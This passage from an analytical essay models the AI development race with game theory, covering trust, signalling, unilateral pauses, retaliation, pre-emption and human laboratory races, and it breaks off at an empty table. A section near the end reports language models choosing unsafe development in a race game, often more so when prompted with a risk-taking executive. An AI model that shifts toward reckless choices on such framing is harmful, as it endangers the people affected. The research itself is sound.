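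Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin answered Aumann in their 1996 survey, *Cheap Talk*. They called a message *self-signalling* if the sender wants the other player to believe it only when it is true, and *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once the other player believed it. A promise to wait in Aumann's game is self-committing but not self-signalling. If B believes A and waits, A gets 9 by waiting and 8 by racing, so A would do better to keep the promise even if it had meant to break it. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

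Their reply works if A is sure that B believes its promise to wait. If A isn't sure, it may make the promise in the hope that B will wait, and then race in case B doesn't. Experiments can test whether people behave this way.

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross ran a well-known experiment for *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). The cautious choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so a player needed to be 80% sure that the partner would also make it. Without messages, pairs almost never reached the better outcome. About half of pairs reached it when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and about nine in ten did when both could. But nobody could gain by deceiving their partner, because the cautious choice earned the same either way (T equalled P).

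Gary Charness tested the harder case, where T is greater than P, in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Messages still led to a high rate of cooperation if the senders wrote them before choosing what to do, but they worked much less well if the senders chose first. Logically the order should make no difference, because the receiver sees the message before choosing in both cases. People seem to treat an announcement as part of making up their minds, and to trust it less when it comes from someone who has already decided.

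In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found more support for Aumann's view. Agreements to play the better equilibrium were fragile when each player had a strict preference about what the other did. Together, the experiments suggest that talk usually helps in a stag hunt, but helps least where the temptation to deceive is greatest. The players were also individuals choosing for themselves with small sums at stake, so the results may not apply to company boards, which have shareholders and lawyers to consider.

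Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from holding the two-way talks that worked best in the laboratory. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, Amodei's proposals include an antitrust waiver that would let companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress. Until they get a waiver, companies may have to rely on public statements, which each makes without knowing what the others will say.

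### When the rival might race whatever happens

Aumann's players know each other's rankings and are unsure only about what the other will do. A developer may also doubt that its rival has the payoffs of a stag hunt. Andrew Kydd's 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* centres on this kind of doubt. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the terms used here, A trusts B to the extent that A thinks B ranks R above T.

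If B has a prisoner's dilemma ranking, it will always race. The chance that B will wait is therefore at most the chance that it has a stag hunt ranking, so A will wait only if the chance of a stag hunt ranking reaches the confidence A needs. When C is 2, if A thinks there is a 25% chance that B would race whatever happened, A will race, however sincerely B promises to wait.

Mistrust can also spread among developers that all prefer restraint. Suppose neither developer knows how the other weighs a catastrophe, but both know how common each view is.

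| The developer's own view of C | Share of developers | Confidence needed | Highest possible chance that the rival waits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | None is enough | 100% | Race |
| 1.7 | 20% | 94% | 90% | Race |
| 2 | 25% | 79% | 70% | Race |
| 3 | 45% | 48% | 45% | Race |

Only the 10% in the top row would race against a rival that was sure to wait. Because of them, no developer can be more than 90% sure that its rival will wait. Developers in the next row need more confidence than that to wait themselves, so they race too. Then nobody can be more than 70% sure, and this continues down the table until everyone races, although nine in ten developers like mutual restraint best.

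Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström proved a general version of this result in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Even if there is only a small chance that a player always prefers to arm, the only equilibrium can be one where an arms race is certain. But if that chance is small enough, talking beforehand can make the race very unlikely. Players in their model differ in how strongly they want to arm, so some messages can carry information that they could not carry in Aumann's game.

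### Actions that inform

A developer whose promises aren't believed can show that it intends to wait by giving up something valuable. Suppose B will wait if it is convinced that A will, and will race otherwise. A might be cautious, with a C of 3, and want to wait if B does, or it might have a C of 1 and always race. Convincing B raises a cautious A's payoff from P to R, a gain of 0.53, and a racing A's payoff from P to T, a gain of 0.30. If A publicly gives up something worth 0.4, B can conclude that A is cautious, because a racing A would lose more than it gained.

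This is reassuring in principle, but the sacrifice required is alarmingly large. It has to be at least 30% of the value of winning safely, or about $600 billion if winning is worth $2 trillion more than coming second.

A penalty for breaking a promise can be far smaller. If its rival waits, a developer with a C of 1 gains only 0.07 by racing instead of waiting too. If it would lose more than that by breaking its promise, it would keep the promise as long as its rival waited, and would then never incur the penalty. When the penalty is money held by a neutral third party, this amounts to outside enforcement. But a company might also lose its best researchers if it broke a promise they cared about, and that penalty needs no outside enforcer.

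Kydd's main example of costly reassurance is the end of the Cold War. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew the army from Afghanistan, announced a cut of half a million troops without waiting for the West to match it, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A Soviet Union planning to attack would hardly have given up so much. In Kydd's account, such gestures have to be large enough to put off a state that is only pretending to be trustworthy, but small enough for an honest state to risk making before it trusts the other side.

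In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory of costly signals to the risk of a preventive attack on a country that is about to build overwhelmingly powerful AI, a risk Katzke and Futerman also describe. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such AI to "trample" them. They are concerned with restraint in how a country uses its power, which the United States could show while developing AI as fast as possible. The problem still resembles the one two AI developers face, since in both cases a player has to convince a suspicious rival that it won't exploit an advantage.

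They use a classification of costly signals that Kai Quek published in 2021. The examples below adapt it to an AI company.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that staff would resign over |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Scrapping a half-finished training run |
| Installment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | A binding contract to fund outside safety research each year |
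| Reducible cost | At once, but it can earn some back by keeping its word | Testing equipment that pays for itself only if the company takes time to use it |

Patell and Guest conclude that it will be hard to tell a restrained country from an aggressive one by costs that only convey information. If the prize is world domination, an aggressive country will willingly bear those costs and wait for its chance. Costs that change what the country later wants to do are more promising, but they are hard to arrange and may have to be larger than voters will accept.

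Two problems make this worse. The *power shift* problem is that how a country behaves today may be weak evidence of how it would behave with overwhelming power. A sum that looks enormous now could also be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The *type shift* problem is that the standard models assume a state's intentions stay the same, but governments change and power can change the people in them. An AI company has a version of both problems. A fine that would hurt it this year might hardly matter once it was far ahead, and a new chief executive may not keep an old one's promises.

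Patell and Guest doubt that public promises, the usual way of tying hands, would work. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary if it seemed to benefit America. Other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they may be unable to if the winner dominates them. The same doubt applies to a company that expects one release to decide the contest.

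They are most pessimistic when everyone is certain that America alone will get these powers. But its rivals may doubt that AI could give any country such power, that America is about to get it, or that America would want to destroy them. A little reassurance may then be enough to keep them below the point at which they would attack. The confidence formula supports this. At a C of 2, a developer that is already 75% sure of its rival needs only four more percentage points. One that is 20% sure needs 59, and its rival may be unable to provide that much reassurance without giving up too much.

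Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make the feared action very difficult or impossible. With these, nobody has to judge anyone's intentions. A company could do something similar by giving up the computers it would need for its next training run. It would lose little if it really meant to wait, but its rival would have to be sure that the company couldn't rent other computers.

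### Should one company pause first?

A company's most direct way to show that it will hold back is to start doing so. In November 2026, several AI safety writers argued publicly about whether a cautious company should do this. The dispute began with *Against SURA*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a critical reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the three demands that Alexander attributes to SURA's supporters. The first is that companies that take the dangers of AI seriously must stop, whether or not their rivals do. The second is that concerned employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. The third is that a country that takes the dangers seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even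 if it expects others such as China to continue. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

He does not oppose a joint pause. His dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March, makes fun of an opponent who keeps attacking an America-only pause when the other speaker has proposed that China stop too. The supporter of the pause admits that China might refuse, or might agree and secretly cheat.

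In November, as Mowshowitz summarises him, Alexander still ranked a global pause first and called it Plan A. But he thought it would probably not happen, and that much of the hope for a good outcome lay in Plan C, which covers everything else. In Plan C, careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe, releasing it just before less careful companies overtake them. If the careful companies stop or lose their concerned staff, nobody will be able to do this. He put the overall chance of disaster at 25%, but thought a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. He also argued that SURA makes Plan A itself less likely.

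On this account, a careful company has a stag hunt ranking. It most prefers that everyone wait, but it would rather race than wait while careless rivals race. Alexander assumes that those rivals always race unless a global agreement stops them, so the careful company races too.

Supporters of stopping unconditionally rank S above P, or think that building something so dangerous is wrong regardless of payoffs. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with the moral argument, and he doubts that people who quit or call for a stop do much damage to Plan C. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI safety writer Oliver Habryka disputes Alexander's estimate, calling it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. If he is right, racing carefully is hardly better than letting others race, so P − S is small and a company needs very little confidence to wait.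 Much of the dispute is therefore about how well Plan C would work rather than about strategy.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as a plan to dominate everyone else, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and so should build powerful AI first. This matters in a stag hunt because rivals can see only what a company does. If careful and ruthless companies both develop as fast as they can, a rival that would have waited for a careful company cannot recognise one.

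In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says he thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller research on new capabilities. It would move staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If this did not lead others to pause, it would resume training. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone, and adapt it later to fit what others do.

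Irving's company also has a stag hunt ranking, since it goes back to racing if its rivals don't follow. Unlike Alexander, Irving thinks some rivals might match a pause if they saw one. Suppose that C is 2 and that both developers will otherwise race. If A pauses visibly and B matches it, A gains R − P, or 0.375. If B keeps racing and A never resumes racing, A loses P − S, or 0.188. Pausing is worthwhile if A thinks there is at least a 33% chance that B will follow.

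If A resumes after a quarter of the race, and its losses build up evenly, it loses only 0.047 and the chance needed falls to 11%. Without a visible first move, A would have to be 79% sure that B was about to wait. The comparison supports Irving's view, provided that A doesn't permanently lose its position by delaying a few months. If B is certain to race, as Alexander assumes, A loses by pausing, however briefly.

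A company could instead promise to pause only if everyone else does. Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 424* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a campaign in March that asked AI companies for this promise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed in principle to something similar, while Anthropic had expressed interest but made no explicit commitment. Alexander called the request reasonable but thought it very unlikely to succeed. A company that makes this promise gives up nothing until the others pause, so one that intended to cheat could make it too.

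Irving argues that promising a conditional pause is not necessarily easier for a company than pausing alone, even if it seems less risky. To keep the promise, the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped and how they will react to what it does, and he says companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company can stop its own training runs without making that judgement, though under his plan it has to make it later, when it decides whether to resume.

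The difficulty of that judgement depends on what the companies agree to stop. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. The article points out that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions about recipes.

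## When racing pays in a single round: repetition and retaliation

In a prisoner's dilemma that two developers play only once, trust is not enough to make them hold back, because each earns more by racing even when it is certain its rival will wait. But AI companies release new systems every few months, and each can respond to what its rival did last time. A developer that races now may face a racing rival in every later round and lose more in those rounds than it gained in this one. Restraint based on this threat is self-enforcing because the rival carries out the punishment.

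### How much the next round has to count

The simplest threat of this kind is *grim trigger*. A developer using it holds back from the first round until either developer races, then races in every later round.

Let δ (delta) be the weight a developer puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. If δ is 0.9, $1 billion in the next round is worth $900 million now. The weight reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it makes little mathematical difference which of the two δ represents. A developer that sees a 90% chance of another comparable round in six months, and values money six months away at 95% of its present worth, has a δ of about 0.86.

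Suppose the rival uses grim trigger. A developer that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + ..., or R / (1 − δ). A developer that races gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a developer gains by racing once. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount it then loses in each later round. The table applies the formula to three prisoner's dilemmas, ending with the original six-month release example. The final column shows how many rounds the game would have to last on average if the developers were perfectly patient, so that δ was only the chance of another round.

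| T | R | P | S | Weight needed | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 3 |

The payoffs have the same ranking in every row, but at a weight of 0.7 mutual restraint can last in the first and third games and not in the second. Knowing that two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not enough to tell whether they can sustain restraint.

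Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives an example that also requires a weight of 0.5, and remarks that only extremely impatient players would find racing tempting. This is reasonable for firms that expect to compete for decades. But AI developers may be just as patient and still have a low δ, because they doubt that the next round will resemble this one.

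In the second row, developers who took turns racing alone would each average 5 per round, more than the 3 they get by both waiting. Game theorists usually exclude such cases by requiring R to be greater than the average of T and S. Taking turns is also much easier to sustain here than both waiting. The developer whose turn it is to wait gets 0 in this round and 10 in the next, so it needs a weight of only about 0.11 to prefer this to racing forever. Two companies could settle into this pattern by alternating which one goes first with each new generation of models. Both would be better off commercially, but one of them would be racing in every round.

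### Choosing between two stable patterns

Repetition makes restraint possible, but racing remains just as stable. If A expects B to race in every round, A does best to race in every round too. Rasmusen describes the general result, known as the folk theorem, that almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future.

The developers therefore still have to trust each other. Take the first game in the table with a weight of 0.75, and suppose each developer either uses grim trigger or always races. Over the whole game, each gets 12 if both use grim trigger and 4 if both always race. If they differ, the one that always races gets 8 and the other gets 3. These totals form a stag hunt, so the stag hunt confidence formula applies. A developer should use grim trigger if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will too.

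A developer that gives future payoffs a weight of 0.6 needs to be 50% confident that its rival will hold back as long as it does, and at a weight of 0.5 it needs to be certain. When T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, is 10, the developer needs 50% confidence even at a weight of 0.8. S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races, does not appear in the grim-trigger condition, but it affects these figures because a developer that trusts the wrong rival gets S in the first round.

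*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) uses "basin of attraction" for the range of beliefs about a rival that make it better to always defect. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) includes uncertainty about the rival when calculating the minimum weight on future payoffs needed to choose grim trigger. By either method, a developer whose weight barely meets the ordinary threshold does better by holding back only if it is certain the rival will too.

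Laboratory experiments support this caution. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from many experiments and found that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience if it could not be an equilibrium. If it could be one, cooperation did not always rise, even when it was also risk-dominant. Players did learn to cooperate when the payoff from cooperation was high enough and the future mattered enough. Developers whose weight on the future is only just above the threshold should therefore not count on restraint.

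### What the threat of retaliation needs

The threat of retaliation can't sustain restraint if both developers know which round will be the last. If they know it will be their tenth release, both will race in that round because neither can be punished later. Since they will race in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start.

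Restraint can unravel even when the end date is uncertain. Rasmusen distinguishes a game with a constant chance of ending from one that will end at an unknown time before a known deadline. The expected time remaining stays the same in the first game but shrinks in the second, where restraint unravels as it would with a fixed last round. Two developers that are both sure the contest will be over by 2030 are in the second kind of game, even if neither knows exactly when it will end.

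In practice the unravelling is probably less complete. It requires each developer to be certain that the other will reason this way, and certain that the other is certain of it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues, in which a small doubt about this is enough to allow cooperation until close to the end. In long experiments with a known number of rounds, people also behave much as they do when the number is unknown, except in the last few rounds. Unfortunately, the systems in an AI race would be most powerful in those last rounds.

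A developer can punish only what it finds out about. Everyone sees a public release, but a company can train or use a model internally without its rival knowing, and it benefits from racing until the rival finds out. Mistakes are also a problem, because under grim trigger one false report of a secret training run would end restraint for good.

A more forgiving strategy is to race for two rounds after each violation and then return to restraint. If both developers follow it and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, it deters racing when the weight is at least 0.62, not much more than the 0.50 that grim trigger needs. When T is 10, the punishment has to last at least four rounds, and with exactly four the weight has to be at least about 0.95.

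In a prisoner's dilemma, P is greater than S, so a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Permanent mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium, which makes grim trigger a believable threat. But after a violation, both developers would prefer to return to restraint. If a developer expects to persuade its rival to do so within a few months, the threat may not deter it.

*Tit for tat* runs into this difficulty sooner. A developer using it holds back at first, then copies its rival's move from the previous round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the rule famous in the early 1980s, when it won both of his tournaments between computer programs. Its success depended partly on the other entrants, and it finished fourteenth out of fifty in a similar tournament two decades later.

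If two developers use tit for tat and one races once, the other races in the next round while the first holds back again. They then take turns racing. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round. If the victim had ignored the first violation, both would have kept getting 3. A patient victim therefore prefers not to retaliate, and a rival that realises this has less reason to hold back.

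The grim-trigger condition assumes that a developer that waited while its rival raced can retaliate by competing just as strongly in the next round. But that developer may have run out of money or lost its best researchers, or the rival's lead may be *decisive*, too large for anyone to overcome.

Suppose a developer gets 5 per round for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Permanent restraint is then worth 30, while racing once and being punished in every later round is worth 14, so restraint is the better choice. This can change if racing alone has some chance of producing a decisive lead, after which the leader gets 5 in every round whatever its rival does. Racing becomes the better choice if that chance is above about 44%, or above about 20% if the lead is worth 10 per round.

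Greater patience barely helps here, although in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma enough patience always makes restraint possible. As the weight approaches 1, the two limits rise only to 50% and 22%, because a patient developer values a permanent lead as much as it fears permanent punishment. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on retaliation in AI, since a developer that expects one release to settle the contest is in effect playing a single round.

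### Why chicken and deadlock are different

In chicken, a developer whose rival has raced would rather hold back than race too. In the earlier example, where developers delay a release but keep using the system internally, T is 12, R is 10, S is 9 and P is 8. The grim-trigger formula gives a threshold of 0.5, but the threat to retaliate is not credible, because if A races and is expected to continue, B gets 9 by holding back and only 8 by retaliating.

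B needs a punishment that it would want to carry out. Both developers could expect that whoever breaks the understanding will then hold back while the other races. The violator would get S in every later round, and restraint would need a weight of at least (T − R) / (T − S), or 0.67 here. Each developer's part in this punishment is a best response to the other's. But the punishment works only if the violator backs down. If A breaks the understanding and keeps racing while B gives way, A gets 12 in every round. The punisher also gets 12, so each developer has a motive to accuse the other falsely.

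No threat works in a deadlock. A developer that always races gets at least P in every round, even if the other developer retaliates, and P is more than the R it would get from mutual restraint. The formula therefore gives a weight above 1, which is impossible.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied a repeated race that looks like a deadlock in each round. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice.

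Each round used the payoffs given earlier, T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Safe development moved a company forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so the average length was nine. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied companies shared them.

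Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned, including the prize. Participants who were unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group, and those who were unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback.

Each round is still a deadlock, but the prize and the setback change the payoffs over the whole game. Two players who are always safe expect 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each before accounting for a setback, but less than 59 once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. In the 60% and 90% groups, therefore, both players do better if both are always safe than if both are always unsafe.

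This doesn't make mutual safety stable. Against a rival that is always safe, a player can be unsafe once, take a half-step lead, and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, being unsafe once brings only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player expects about 99 units instead of 59. The earlier result that mutual safety is an equilibrium above a maximum risk of about 51.5% holds only if players can't change course during the race.

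Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting safe (tit for tat) and the other starting unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, both players start unsafe and stay unsafe in every equilibrium among the four strategies. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to play tit for tat.

Even that equilibrium depends on the short list of strategies. Suppose a player facing tit for tat is safe for four rounds, unsafe in the fifth, and safe again afterwards. There is a 20% chance that the race ends in the fifth round, in which case the player expects about 87 units instead of 55. Otherwise the rival catches up in the sixth round, the two finish level, and the risk of a setback leaves the player about 5 units worse off on average. Overall, the player gains about 2 units by cheating, because the race may end before the rival can retaliate.

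Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, did not predict unsafe choices either.

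The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a participant would be unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later, though this link was weaker. Both players' earlier choices influence everything that follows, so these associations may not show what caused any particular choice.

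The link between falling behind and unsafe choices is statistically weak and narrower than the paper's title suggests. It appeared when both players had chosen safely in the previous round. When the participant had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the reverse, that participants who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafely again. Averaged over all situations, participants made slightly more unsafe choices when they were ahead, although this could easily be chance. The experiment gives some reason to worry about a careful developer that falls behind, but it does not show that developers who are behind are generally more reckless.

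### The same race played by language models

In August 2026, a group that included Domingos and Han had AI systems play the race game. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 340 of the human participants with 60 plays by each of seven language models. Each model played against copies of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The next table shows how often people and five of the models were unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

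| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose unsafe development less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no such pattern. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each model played only ten races at each risk level, so small differences mean little.

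GPT-5.4-nano has nearly the same average as people but doesn't play like them. The rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, with 48% of the weight in a statistical model of their choices. Its weight was 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, 4% for GPT-5-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. People also varied far more among themselves. When the plays were sorted into eleven common patterns, people's plays fell into all eleven, while every play by Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns that began with both sides safe.

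Instructions could outweigh the incentives. Depending on the model, unsafe choices were 50 to 98 percentage points more common when the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks than when it described the executive as very cautious. This is another reason for a company to be wary of asking a model whether to delay a release.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The comprehension tests mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models might do better, but until they are given the same tests, their choices are weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

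### What a race for £2 can show about developers

The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and the session took about 20 minutes. Participants decided alone, couldn't talk to their rivals, and had no investors, staff or customers to answer to. A board deciding whether to delay a product worth billions might calculate more carefully or be under much greater pressure to win.

Each setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe caused by one developer's system could ruin its careful rival too. The percentages at which mutual safety becomes better or stable therefore depend on the experiment's prize and rules, and can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI has to be before real companies will wait.

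The experiment cannot confirm the grim-trigger threshold either, because each of its rounds is a deadlock and the prize comes only at the end. The repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Dal Bó and Fréchette studied are a better test of the threshold. People in the experiment answered unsafe choices with unsafe choices. This finding is the most likely to carry over to developers, since players in many other repeated games also copy their rivals. This habit can deter a company from racing first, but if one company races anyway, or its rival wrongly believes it has, the same habit can keep both racing.

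## When the choice is a date: pre-emption, waiting and detection lag

In a repeated-game model, developers choose at fixed moments, but real developers set their own timetables. A company can release a month earlier than it planned, or quietly go from half speed to full speed, and its rival may not find out for some time. Whether restraint lasts then depends on how much a developer can gain before its rival can respond.

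### Pre-emption

Suppose A and B are each testing a new system that becomes more valuable as testing continues. The first to release, after t months of testing, earns t billion dollars, up to 12 billion in month 12. The other earns 4 billion regardless of when the first releases. If both release in month 12, each has an even chance of earning 12 billion or 4 billion, so each expects (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 billion.

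They won't wait that long. If A releases a day early, it gets almost 12 billion. B can anticipate this and release a day before A, and A can anticipate that too. The release date moves earlier until month 4, when the first developer earns 4 billion, the same as the second. Each ends up with half of what it would have expected in month 12.

Economists call this *pre-emption*. Each developer plans to release slightly before it expects the other to, so the release date keeps getting earlier until going first no longer has an advantage. Neither would otherwise hurry, since a release in month 1 would earn only 1 billion.

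Great uncertainty about whether a technology will work can make waiting attractive again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which rival firms both delay, like marathon runners who keep pace with one another before the sprint. Waiting is also more attractive when the rival can respond quickly. If B could release its own system the day after A's, A would gain only a day's head start by going early. The incentive to pre-empt is strongest when the first release decides the winner.

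### When the first release could ruin both sides

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies this reasoning to two states about to deploy AGI. The first deployment ends the contest. If the system does what its builders intend, the leader gets the system's value, and the follower gets a small share or nothing. If it doesn't, both states suffer the same catastrophe. The leader also pays the cost of deployment.

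To illustrate the formulas, suppose the system is worth 100, deployment costs 10, each state loses 1,000 if ruin occurs, and the follower's share is zero. After 16 months of safety research, the system has an 80% chance of working as intended.

- Leader: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130
- Follower: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Leading is better than following by 70, since the shared loss of 200 cancels out. A state prefers to lead whenever the system is worth more than 10 / 0.8 = 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the system is worth more than (10 + 200) / 0.8 = 262.5. The "suicide region" lies between these two values. If the loss from ruin is 2,000, the upper value rises to 512.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

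The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first and isn't struck avoids the war, so waiting is worth 0 rather than −200. With the same figures, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 262.5, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

If the risk stayed at 20% and the system's value at 100, mutual waiting could still be stable, as in the one-shot version of this race, because never deploying is worth 0. But the model assumes that safety research makes the system safer over time, which undermines waiting. If the chance of success reaches 80% in month 16 and keeps rising along the model's curve, it passes 92% in about month 25. From then on, deploying first has a positive expected payoff, so each state can expect the other to deploy eventually and will want to deploy just before the other does. This moves the date earlier,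 as in the release example, until leading and following have the same expected payoff. With these figures, that happens after about one month of research, when the chance of success is 10% and both states expect to lose 900.

That date depends on assuming that the follower gets nothing and has no chance to respond, so it shouldn't be taken literally. The result still points to a weakness in any pause that will end once the technology is safe enough, since each side has a reason to finish slightly early. The two sides would need to agree both to wait and on how to stop waiting.

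A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to go first, which the paper calls the "saviour premium". Suppose each state puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Each expects that going first will reduce the risk of ruin by 10 percentage points, which it values at 100. The advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170, and each state would now deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying. The more harmful ruin would be, the worse the race becomes, because the premium rises. Both states can reason this way, although they can't both be right about who is more careful.

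### Choosing a speed

Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that one move ends the contest. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of all its past development. The model's safety threshold advances at speed g, between 0 and 1. A system whose capability exceeds this threshold exposes both firms to a *hazard*, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

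Until then, a firm's profit rises at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and falls at rate β (beta) with its rival's. If α is 2 and β is 1, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's profit by about 22%, and an extra 0.1 for its rival lowers it by about 10%. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

*Racing* means developing at full speed all the time. *Pacing*, for two firms that are level with the safety threshold, means moving along it at speed g. While pacing, the firms face no risk of disaster and their systems keep improving. If g is 0.5, they develop at half speed.

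Which of these patterns can last depends on how the hazard compares with two boundary values. Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, and avoids the hazard. Pacing is therefore better for both if the hazard is above 0.5.

A firm that slows while its rival keeps the same speed gives up more than if both slowed, because it doesn't benefit from the rival slowing. It loses growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1 here, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if it removes a hazard greater than 1.

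In reality, the hazard probably rises as capability moves further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise a rising hazard by its *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth the same as under the rising hazard. It is an average of the hazards along the race, with less weight on later ones because firms discount the future and may not survive to face them. If the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold and the discount rate is 3, the effective hazard is 0.9. At a discount rate of 2, it is about 1.12, because more patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. A change in the discount rate alone can therefore move two firms across a boundary.

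### The three regions and the one-shot classes

To compare these results with the one-shot classes, suppose both firms start level on the threshold and each makes one permanent choice between pacing and racing. The payoffs below are multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time, with a discount rate of 3.

| Hazard | R | T | S | P | One-shot class | When firms can respond at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
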